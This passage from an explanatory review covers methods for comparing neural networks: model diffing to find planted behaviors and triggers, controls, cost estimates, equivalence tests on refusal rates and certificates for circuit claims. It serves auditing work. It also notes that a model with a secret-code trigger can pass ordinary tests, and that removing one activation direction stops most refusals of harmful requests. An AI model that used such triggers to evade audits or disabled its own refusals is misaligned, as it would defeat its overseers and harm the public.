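The study introduces two methods. One works on the weights. It subtracts the original model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and splits each difference into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

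ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It then keeps only the largest pattern, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the planted behavior there and that smaller patterns mostly interfere.

The other method, adversarial decoding, needs only the models' logits. It amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and those of a reference model, so that words normally too improbable to appear can be produced. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a revealing word a log-probability of −8 and the reference gives it −12, while both give the ordinary next word −0.1. Adding twice the difference to the fine-tuned model's scores raises the revealing word to 0 and leaves the ordinary word at −0.1, so the revealing word becomes the top choice.

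The weight method did substantially better than the best earlier methods on the models trained with documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained with transcripts. Adversarial decoding matched the weight method's performance, and also worked without the original model by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

The paper concludes that model diffing is effective for auditing behavior, but the difference in results between the two kinds of training supports a narrower conclusion. Twenty of the 33 models in the study by Minder and colleagues were also trained on synthetic documents, so much of the best evidence for model diffing comes from one way of training a behavior into a model. Developers have less reason to trust a negative result when they are looking for a behavior that a model learned from conversations.

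### Comparing outputs with a language model

Adversarial decoding performed as well as the weight method without access to the weights. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how much an even simpler comparison of models' answers can find. They gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts and analyzed the responses in two ways.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model gives more harmful advice". The feature-based method runs all the responses through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. These features reflect how the third model represents the text, so the method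 does not examine the internals of the two models being compared. The study therefore doesn't show that comparing outputs can replace crosscoders or activation differences.

A language model tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each difference appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two methods performed about equally on both measures. The simpler method tended to describe general behavior, while the feature-based one picked out details of wording and punctuation.

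In a comparison of a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave such advice identified the correct model every time, but the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new prompts, about 17. Only the simpler method found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, which the feature-based method reported as more vertical bars and hyphens. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

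Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. They detected real side effects, shorter and poorer answers, but not the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in its responses to these prompts, and that few of the prompts gave it a chance to.

Comparing outputs is a good way to find differences in length, tone or format, which might be hard to recognize in a list of changed features. It also works on models whose weights are private. But it can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the text. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption, but they didn't test this. An internal comparison would still need inputs on which the assumption is active and a way to recognize the feature that represents it.

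## Controls, reliability and cost of the measurements

Most of these instruments return a number for any two networks, even two identical ones. The number is evidence of a hidden difference only if it falls outside the range the instrument gives for networks without one. Researchers establish that range with null comparisons, which use networks that have identical weights or differ only in random seed. A finding of no difference also needs a control, because an instrument that never detects anything would give the same result. For this control, researchers plant a known difference in one network and check that the instrument detects it.

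### The same weights measured twice

Measuring the same network twice shows how much the result varies by chance. Results can vary because noise sweeps, Lanczos spectra and estimates of the local learning coefficient all use random numbers, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. CKA needs a different check, because two networks with identical weights always score 1 on the same inputs. Recomputing the CKA score for one pair of networks on several samples of inputs shows how much it depends on the sample.

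Chance variation can easily hide a real difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each of three coding agents on the language model GLM-5.3 and compares them with earlier runs on a smaller version of the model. The larger model did better on average, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have done better 28% of the time.

In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind used identical models as a control for a diffing agent, a language model that questions two other models and reports how their behavior differs. The agent saw only the models' answers. It had up to ten turns, and in each it could request up to five samples from both models. It was told to assume that the models were identical until strong evidence showed otherwise. The team ran it with 50 random seeds. It had a low rate of false findings when the models were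 identical, and the team expects to reduce that rate further by having a separate agent check each hypothesis.

### Planted differences

The same team then gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French. The instruction applied only to certain prompts, such as those under 30 words long. Another language model checked each prompt and added the instruction only when it applied, so the two models should have behaved alike on all other prompts. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behavior and half for identifying the trigger, with partial credit for a narrower version of either.

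The agent often solved these cases at least in part, and it was better at finding the behavior than the trigger. In the French case, it correctly reported that the model answered short prompts in French. In another case, the model was supposed to use British spelling whenever a prompt contained a spelling error, but the agent reported only that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. That question contains no spelling error, so both answers should have come from the same model without the instruction, and the finding was probably a false alarm.

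A planted difference is a poor control if it has large side effects. The team also tried a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. Both methods in the study by Kempf and colleagues had failed on the same kind of model. The agent again missed the assumption but found real changes, such as shorter and plainer answers. The team attributes the miss to the test model, whose training had changed much more than the intended behavior.

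The planted difference should also be about as large as the differences that matter. In the coding study, one planned change moved the score by seven standard errors, even though the same design could not rank the three agents. The design can therefore detect large effects, but this result is little evidence of whether it can detect small ones. Planting the same difference at several strengths would show where detection begins to fail.

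### Networks that differ only in random seed

Networks trained from different seeds have different weights and somewhat different representations, even when developers would treat them as interchangeable. Comparing them shows how large a difference ordinary training produces.

In a hypothetical example, a developer changes the training recipe of a small model and finds a CKA of 0.90 between the old and new versions. The developer then trains five networks with the old recipe, using different seeds, and computes CKA for all ten pairs. If those scores lie between 0.86 and 0.94, the new recipe changed the representation no more than a new seed would. If they lie between 0.97 and 0.99, the 0.90 is cause for concern, because it is more than three times as far from 1 as the score of any pair of seeds.

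The baseline should be built by repeating the step that separates the two models. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so even a seriously altered copy may resemble the original more than two independently trained networks resemble each other. A better baseline for such a copy is a set of copies fine-tuned on harmless data with different seeds.

The random seed sometimes affects a measurement more than the change under study does. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the strength of a training penalty across three seeds. The seeds explained 57–69% of the variance in the representational measures, and the penalty 13–29%. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), by contrast, the pattern of CKA scores between a language model's own layers was nearly the same across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. The size of the seed effect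 evidently depends on the measure and the training setup, so researchers can't use another study's baseline for seed variation.

A seed baseline can also be too wide or too narrow. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in seed. Two of them had a much larger KL divergence from the rest, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Including them would widen the baseline and could hide a real difference. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that running a public training script twice with its default command produced two networks with nearly the same weights. Researchers could easily mistake such networks for independent ones, and a baseline built from them would be so narrow that almost any other pair would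 exceed it.

Small models may not be reliable substitutes for large ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the KL divergence between seeds falls early in training and then rises sharply. It later falls again only in larger models.

The pairs in a seed baseline are not independent measurements, because each network appears in several pairs. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used ten seeds for each of three training objectives, which gives 45 pairs per objective, with each network in nine of them. The study therefore estimated uncertainty by leaving out one network at a time.

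### Shuffled inputs and the search for the best layer

High similarity scores need a baseline as well, because CKA is biased upward when inputs are few relative to neurons. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a debiased version of CKA largely removes this effect for random data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure:

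1. Compute the score with each input matched to itself in the two networks.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, which pairs each input with an arbitrary other one, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle K times and count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the original.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by K + 1. The result is a p-value, the probability of such a high score if the networks were unrelated.

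With 19 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) used 256 random pairings for most of its comparisons, which lowers the limit to about 0.004. It also warns against treating a single random pairing as a baseline.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, so some pair may score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search after each shuffle. With their corrections, the evidence that vision and language models become more alike overall as they grow largely disappeared. The same inputs still tended to be close neighbors in both kinds of model.

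Shuffling only tests whether two networks are more alike than unrelated ones. Most networks trained on similar data should pass, so a low p-value is no evidence that two models are equivalent. Only the seed baseline shows whether they differ more than networks trained the same way from different random seeds.

### Several instruments on the same models

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured representations and relearning in the same models. They made Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, unlearn 100 sets of text one after another by raising its loss on them. They measured drift, which is how far the activations had moved along the original model's two main directions, averaged over layers. They then fine-tuned the model on the unlearned text to see whether its accuracy on that text would return to 78.9%, the level before unlearning.

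| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Drift | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | About 0% | 133 | 2.1% |

Accuracy collapsed in all three cases, but only the model with the large drift failed to recover. CKA and Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to each weight by averaging squared gradients, also separated the two mild cases from the severe one. This agreement covers only extreme cases. The two smaller drifts had standard deviations of about 6 across four seeds, so the drift measure could not rank them.

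Drift also doesn't predict recovery unless we know what data the model relearned from. Xu and colleagues tried a more selective unlearning method, which caused a drift of 11.8. When they fine-tuned the model on text it was supposed to retain, accuracy on the unlearned text rose only from 37.8% to 46.9%. Models in the table with similar drift recovered fully, but they had relearned from the unlearned text itself.

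Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared the local learning coefficient with quantization in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest quantization that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. Over much of training, the number of quantization levels needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). The fit excludes checkpoints outside that range. Both measurements rise during training, so the fit doesn't show that they would rank two finished models with equal loss in the same order.

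Weight noise and curvature agree less well. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both to predict the generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss, in image classifiers. They combined each measurement with a measure of the network's complexity, and predicted that if one classifier was both flatter and less complex than another, it would have the smaller gap.

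For one architecture, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, the trace of the Hessian gave the wrong order for 49.5% of such pairs, about as bad as guessing. Noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size gave the wrong order for only 3.4%. The trace and the largest eigenvalue usually gave similar results, so the strength of the disturbance mattered more than the choice of curvature statistic. Measuring complexity from the logits instead reduced the trace's error to 4.1%. For another architecture, no combination had an error below about 28%.

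Weight noise may also help researchers interpret representational similarity. Braun and colleagues proved for two-layer networks without ReLUs that robustness to weight noise limits how a network can represent its inputs, while robustness to input noise does not. A low CKA score is therefore more surprising between two networks that both tolerate weight noise than between two that don't.

Loss barriers are also somewhat related to robustness. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that when a low-loss straight line joined two transformers, matching them gave a model that classified noisy images better than the original (22.5% accuracy against 18.0% under the strongest Gaussian noise). Without such a line, the matched model did badly even on clean images.

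Measurements of outputs and of representations can support opposite conclusions. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that several unlearning methods did well on output tests, but CKA suggested that they had mostly changed the last layer and left the earlier ones intact.

Two ways of comparing activations can also give conflicting results. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compared CKA with a score based on groups of neurons that become active together. CKA was 0.91 between two unrelated models, ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, but 0.001 between a Vicuna model and a copy with half its weights pruned. The new score ranked the pairs more sensibly, with 0.68 for the related pair and 0.32 for the unrelated one. However, this score is the highest of 4,096 correlations between groups, with no shuffled baseline, so chance may inflate it.

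In the following table, a false alarm is a reading that suggests a difference when no difference of interest exists, and a miss is a reading that fails to show a real difference.

| Instrument | Access needed | What the reading ignores | Main source of noise | What it has predicted | False alarms and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Weights, gradients | All but the steepest direction | Step size, choice of data | An approximate upper limit on forgetting | False alarm: rescaled neurons. Miss: damage from large weight changes |
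| Local learning coefficient | Weights, gradients | Rescaling, width of the low-loss region | Sampler settings | Tolerance of quantization over part of training | False alarm: networks of different sizes. Miss: different responses to rounding |
| Fine-tuning curves | Weights, training | Tasks and recipes not tried | Order of examples | Return of unlearned skills, scores after longer training | False alarm: a gap at only one learning rate. Miss: a difference on another task |
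| Noise and compression sweeps | Weights | How the network computes its answers | Random draws | Generalization gap in most architectures tested | False alarm: rescaled neurons. Miss: weights that the test inputs don't use |
| Interpolation | Weights, same architecture | Everything off the straight line | Alignment of neurons | Reliance on shortcuts in text classifiers | False alarm: reordered neurons. Miss: different mechanisms without a barrier |
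| CKA | Activations | Rotation, order and overall scale of neurons | Number and choice of inputs | Recovery after unlearning in extreme cases | False alarm: one stretched neuron. Miss: unrelated models at 0.91 |
| Model diffing | Usually weights or activations, sometimes only outputs | Features inactive on the chosen text | Interpretation by people or models | Topic of narrow fine-tuning | False alarm: shared features that look exclusive. Miss: the assumed user gender |

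### The cost for a model with 7 billion weights

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight per token, and a full gradient takes about 6, including the forward pass. For 7 billion weights and one million tokens, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for a forward pass and 4.2 × 10¹⁶ for a gradient. The table gives the compute needed per model, with times that assume a single processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and ignore memory limits.

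| Measurement | Assumptions | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | One forward pass | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 35 seconds |
| Fine-tuning probe, one run | Training once on the million tokens, with ten loss measurements on 100,000 held-out tokens | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 minutes |
| Critical sharpness | Six forward passes | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning probe, nine runs | Three seeds at three learning rates | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 21 minutes |
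| Noise sweep | Five strengths with ten draws each, plus the unmodified model | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 30 minutes |
| Lanczos iteration | 100 steps with two gradients each | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 hours |

The figure for critical sharpness leaves out the one gradient needed to compute the update direction. Including it raises the total to 1.3 × 10¹⁷, more than twice the compute of one fine-tuning run. The Lanczos figure could also be too low, because 100 steps may not be enough, and Kalra and colleagues warn that iterative methods of this kind sometimes fail to converge. Using fewer tokens would reduce the compute for every measurement in proportion, but the readings would be noisier.

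Controls can take more compute than the measurements. Obtaining a seed baseline by fine-tuning five copies on 10 million tokens each takes 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, 150 times as many as one forward pass. Pretraining a single new copy on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, 10,000 times as many as the Lanczos run. A seed baseline is therefore practical for fine-tuned versions of a model but rarely for models pretrained from scratch. Two other controls, measuring the same weights twice and shuffling the inputs, require no training.

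### What to measure first

A tester with limited compute should start with one forward pass through each model on the same text. The saved activations are enough to compute CKA, its shuffled baseline and the average activation differences. The average differences often reveal the topic of narrow fine-tuning. These results can help the tester choose which layers or subjects to examine next, but testing should continue even if CKA is high.

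The next step should be a short fine-tuning probe on the skill of most concern. It takes less compute than critical sharpness and directly measures the model's response to fine-tuning, which curvature only predicts. In the oracle-matching experiment, such a test distinguished models with nearly the same outputs. If the developer plans to compress the model, the tester should try the same compression at this stage, because each setting needs only one more forward pass to measure the loss.

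Before adding another type of measurement, the tester should repeat the probe with other seeds and learning rates and, if the budget allows, on copies that differ only in seed. Without those repeats, a gap between two loss curves could be chance. The tester should then run a noise sweep, because it may reveal fragility to unplanned changes. Two noise strengths and a few random draws are enough to start.

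The Lanczos iteration should come last, because it takes 150 times as much compute as one fine-tuning run and because the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that noise of a realistic size is often more informative than curvature at a single point. Interpolation and the study of individual features are most useful once another test has found a difference to explain.

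## What a finite number of tests can establish

Two networks can differ substantially even when a test detects no difference between them. Suppose one network refuses 25 of 500 harmless requests (5%) and another refuses 35 of 500 (7%). An ordinary significance test doesn't detect a difference (p = 0.18). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.9 percentage points, so the second network could be refusing about twice as often as the first.

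Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that when a test finds no significant difference, we can conclude only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. The test may have been too small to detect one. Treating this result as evidence of sameness also rewards weak testing, because the result is easier to get when a developer collects fewer responses.

### Reversing the burden of proof

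An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two models do differ, and the data have to contradict it. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens describes a version called the two one-sided tests procedure:

1. Before testing, fix an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that will still count as no difference.
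2. Test whether the data contradict a true difference of m or more.
3. Test whether the data contradict a true difference of −m or less.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests succeed.

At an error rate of 5%, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. A small sample gives a wide interval, which now makes equivalence harder to establish. No sample can show that the difference is exactly zero.

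A tester who runs both the ordinary test and the equivalence test can get four combinations of results. The examples in the table assume refusal rates near 5% and a margin of one percentage point.

| Responses per model | Observed difference, in points | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,100 | 0.1 | −0.46 to 0.66 | −0.57 to 0.77 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
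| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.23 to 0.77 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |
| 8,100 | 1.5 | 0.94 to 2.06 | 0.83 to 2.17 | Different, equivalence not shown |
| 500 | 0.5 | −1.77 to 2.77 | −2.20 to 3.20 | Undetermined |

A difference can therefore be real and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests language models on puzzles in English and Korean, found four models whose scores differed detectably between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points. The margin was 10 points, so each model's scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent.

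Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route tokens among their parts. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were at 0.03. The study also included a model with another type of router as a control. Its 90% interval, −0.041 to −0.025, fell outside both margins but within 0.05, the widest margin in the study, so the control would have counted as equivalent at 0.05.

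This is why the margin has to be set before testing, with a reason for its size. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. That reason does not settle what margin safety requires. Compression researchers often skip this step. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

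### Sample size for comparing two refusal rates

Suppose two models both refuse about 5% of requests, and a developer wants to show that their rates differ by less than one percentage point. If each model answers its own independent sample of requests, the number of responses needed per model is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)²/m².

Here p is the refusal rate, 0.05, and m is the margin, 0.01. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. Setting z₂ to 1.282 gives an 80% chance of declaring equivalence if the true rates are equal. The procedure fails if either of its two tests fails, so this value of z₂ allows each test a 10% chance of failing. The result is about 8,100 responses per model.

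With that many responses, each model would refuse about 400 times, and the comparison would succeed only if the two totals differed by no more than about 35. Halving the margin would quadruple the required sample to about 32,500. A small true difference between the models would also call for a larger sample. For example, if the true refusal rates were 4.75% and 5.25%, an 80% chance of success would require about 23,500 responses per model.

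Giving both models the same requests can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. The share of requests that only one model refuses then replaces 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 here. If that share is 2%, about 1,700 requests are enough.

Singh used public evaluations of compressed models to calculate how many questions such a test needs. In the median comparison, the two models differed in correctness on 12% of questions. For a margin of two percentage points, Singh's formula then gives 1,855 questions if both models answer the same ones and 7,722 if they answer separate samples. The number depends on how often the models differ in correctness, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a very difficult science test, required 749 questions, while MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which models score higher, required 2,164.

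These counts are somewhat too low for two-sided equivalence. Singh's formula allows each of the two tests a 20% chance of failing, so when the true accuracies are equal, both succeed only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance that both succeed would require about 39% more questions, or roughly 2,570 instead of 1,855.

Even by the lower count, ordinary evaluations can have far too few questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics questions, but the formula gives 2,730 as the number needed. The versions' accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, yet on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. In five of eight such comparisons, calibrating the compression with different sample texts reversed the ranking of the two methods.

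More questions can't correct an unstable scoring rule, however. In another of Singh's tests, changing how the software extracted the final answer from the same model output raised the model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Bounding a difference that never appears

Comparing rates is of little use for very rare behavior. If one model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and another never does, their rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than a one-point margin. The tester can instead run both models on the same inputs and check whether any outputs differ.

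If outputs differ on a share ε of inputs, the chance of seeing no difference in n independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on ε of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Eypasch and colleagues recommended this rule for surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Showing with 95% confidence that outputs differ on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 trials without a difference.

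That bound may still be too weak. At a rate of one in 100,000, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could give 100 differing outputs daily. A tester who finds one difference can't discard it and start counting again. With one difference in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, so lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 474,000 trials.

The tester also has to define what counts as a difference, because two copies of the same language model will often write different answers by chance. The tester can make both models always choose their most probable token, or can compare a simpler outcome, such as whether each model complied with a dangerous request. If the tester compares a simpler outcome, the bound applies only to that outcome.

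### The evidence available per trial

The same kind of calculation applies to claims about a network's internal computation, or mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which of these claims experiments can establish and how many trials that takes. In each trial, researchers intervene on the network, for example by replacing some activations, and record an outcome, such as whether the answer changes. A certificate is a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim. The probability that it ever leads researchers to assert a false claim must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

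The number of trials depends on the information distance, D*. Imagine every mechanism that would make the claim false. Each predicts some distribution of outcomes for each intervention, and the KL divergence from the true distribution measures the average evidence that one trial provides against it. The hardest false mechanism to rule out is the one that looks most like the truth. D* is the evidence per trial against that mechanism when the experimenter divides the trials among the interventions in the best way:

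D* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)].

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use intervention a, Pₐ is the true distribution of outcomes, and P′ₐ is the distribution under a false mechanism θ′.

He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, where log is the natural logarithm. At α = 5% and D* = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. They also construct a certificate that approaches this minimum as α tends to zero, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand. At ordinary error rates, the minimum underestimates the number of trials needed. In one simulation, the certificate took 4.65 times the minimum at an α of about 5%, and came within 7% of it only when α was extremely small.

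The 3/n rule is a special case of this formula. Suppose the claim is that two models' outputs differ on fewer than a share ε of inputs, and in fact they never differ. The nearest false possibility is that they differ on exactly ε of inputs. Every trial then produces a match, which has a probability of 1 if the outputs never differ and 1 − ε under the false possibility. The evidence per trial is therefore

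D* = log[1/(1 − ε)],

which is about ε when ε is small. At α = 5%, the minimum is about 3/ε trials, so n trials give a bound of 3/n. Strictly speaking, this is a limiting case, because the theorem assumes that every outcome has some chance of occurring.

The formula also applies when the outputs occasionally differ. If they differ on one in 200,000 inputs, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes at least 1.95 million trials on average, compared with 300,000 if they never differ.

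### When more output tests cannot help

D* is zero if some false mechanism gives the same results as the true one in every available trial. A certificate would then assert the claim equally often under either mechanism. Since it can assert a false claim with probability at most α, it can assert the claim with probability at most α even when the claim is true, no matter how many trials it uses. The theorem behind L-STATE relies on similar reasoning.

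The balanced and lopsided two-weight networks compute the same function. If the tester sees only outputs, D* is therefore zero for any claim that is true of one network and false of the other.

He and colleagues built a pair of networks whose internal connections differ more. Each network has four units that are either on or off. Every unit in the first network reads the other three, while the units in the second form a chain in which each reads only the one before it. The tester sets one unit as the input and reads an output unit two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units.

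The researchers used integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness, because they needed an internal property that they could compute exactly in such small networks. It is 0.28 bits in the first network and zero in the chain. No number of output tests at the two-step delay can establish that it is above zero in the first network. A tester who can also record one internal unit needs about 17 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network, and a tester who can record all four units needs about four.

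However, the outputs are equal only at this delay, and comparable outputs after one or three steps differ. The pair therefore shows the limits of one set of output tests, while the two-weight networks match on every output test.

Looking inside a network may not help either if the recording omits an important part of it. In some of the networks studied, the recorded data depended only on the product of two hidden units' fidelities, which measure how far each unit's accuracy exceeds chance. Longer recordings of the other units could not determine each fidelity separately, but intervening once on a hidden unit could.

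### Equal accuracy with circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each network had six hidden units and correctly classified all 64 six-bit strings. The networks therefore gave the same answers on these strings, although their probabilities may have differed.

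The team then looked for each network's circuit, the smallest set of units that carries the answer:

1. Let the network read the first three bits of one string and, separately, the first three bits of another, called the donor.
2. Copy the activations of a chosen set of hidden units from the donor run into the other run.
3. Let the network read three more bits, and check whether its answer is the one that the donor's first three bits would require.

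A set counted as sufficient if this succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks, and four units in one network. The researchers calculated each success rate over all 512 combinations of bits, so sampling error can't explain the differences.

The strict threshold can make similar networks look different, though. If a network's best pair of units succeeds 90.1% of the time, its circuit has two units, but at 89.9% it would need at least three. This problem appears in the team's measurements of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The models' task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The circuits were made up of attention heads, of which each model has 144.

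| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best pair | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Median interventions to certify the 90% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 3 or 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
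| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

All five seed models have two-head circuits at the 90% threshold, but two of them need a third head at 95%. Each of the best pairs combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, so the models probably work more alike than the circuit sizes at 95% suggest. In one model, the circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

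The last column shows why D* matters in practice. For the claim that some set of at most two heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, D* is the KL divergence between the best set's success rate and the 90% threshold. For seed 81 it is about 0.043, so the minimum is about 70 interventions. The median audit took 391, partly because it also had to find the best of 106 candidate sets. Seed 343's best pair barely passes the threshold, and the audit took nearly 200 times as many interventions. When the success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

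Researchers often estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept any set whose estimate passes. This is risky when they test many sets, because one may pass by luck. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The 3,600 audits that used the certificates accepted none of these claims.

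### Claims registered before testing

The team also tested seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were completing the same kind of sentence, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the researchers searched for small sets of heads and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot. They then registered their claims, along with the amount of testing they expected to need, and tested the claims on new prompts.

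They registered 224 claims, tested 223 and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the registered 80% prediction range, so a pilot can give a useful estimate of how many a claim will need.

The success rate of 220 out of 223 doesn't measure how often claims about circuits are true, because the team registered claims that the pilot had already supported. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so it doesn't guarantee that all 220 are true. However, every certified set passed its threshold again on an independent sample.

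Showing that no smaller circuit suffices takes more tests, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing each head in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the results established the circuit's exact size. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the circuit had two heads in the 1.5-billion-weight model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-weight models.

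In five models, 120 to 200 trials were also enough to certify that removing one direction from the activations would prevent more than 90% of refusals of harmful requests. Removing it reduced refusal rates on 572 such requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Comparing two models' refusal rates alone would not show whether removing a single direction would prevent most refusals in both.

### Conditions on the guarantees

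All of these sample sizes assume independent trials. If a tester makes 100 small variations on each of 3,000 prompts, the resulting 300,000 prompts may provide little more information than the original 3,000. The 3/n bound would then be one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Repeating the same questions causes a similar problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence with three runs per condition, but cautions that its runs reflect server randomness rather than independent samples. It suggests comparing the 5,000 individual answers instead.

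The calculations for refusal rates also assume that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. Checking the results after every batch and stopping when they look favorable raises the chance of a false claim above 5%. The certificates of He and colleagues allow repeated checks.

The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter. A model that behaves differently only when a prompt contains a secret code could easily pass 300,000 ordinary prompts. The bound of one in 100,000 would be correct for ordinary prompts, but anyone who knew the code could produce the difference every time.

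A certificate for a circuit covers even less. If we certify that three attention heads carry the answer when a model recalls capitals in one prompt format, we still know little about other tasks or formats. Two models that each use three heads may also compute the answer differently within them. Certifying that two whole models work alike would require listing every internal property that matters and testing each one.

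The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the team ran each live audit only once. The minimum amount of testing required follows from standard statistical arguments, but the longer proofs and the results on language models still need independent checks.

### Proving equivalence on every input

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a verifier tries to prove a property for every input in a specified region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

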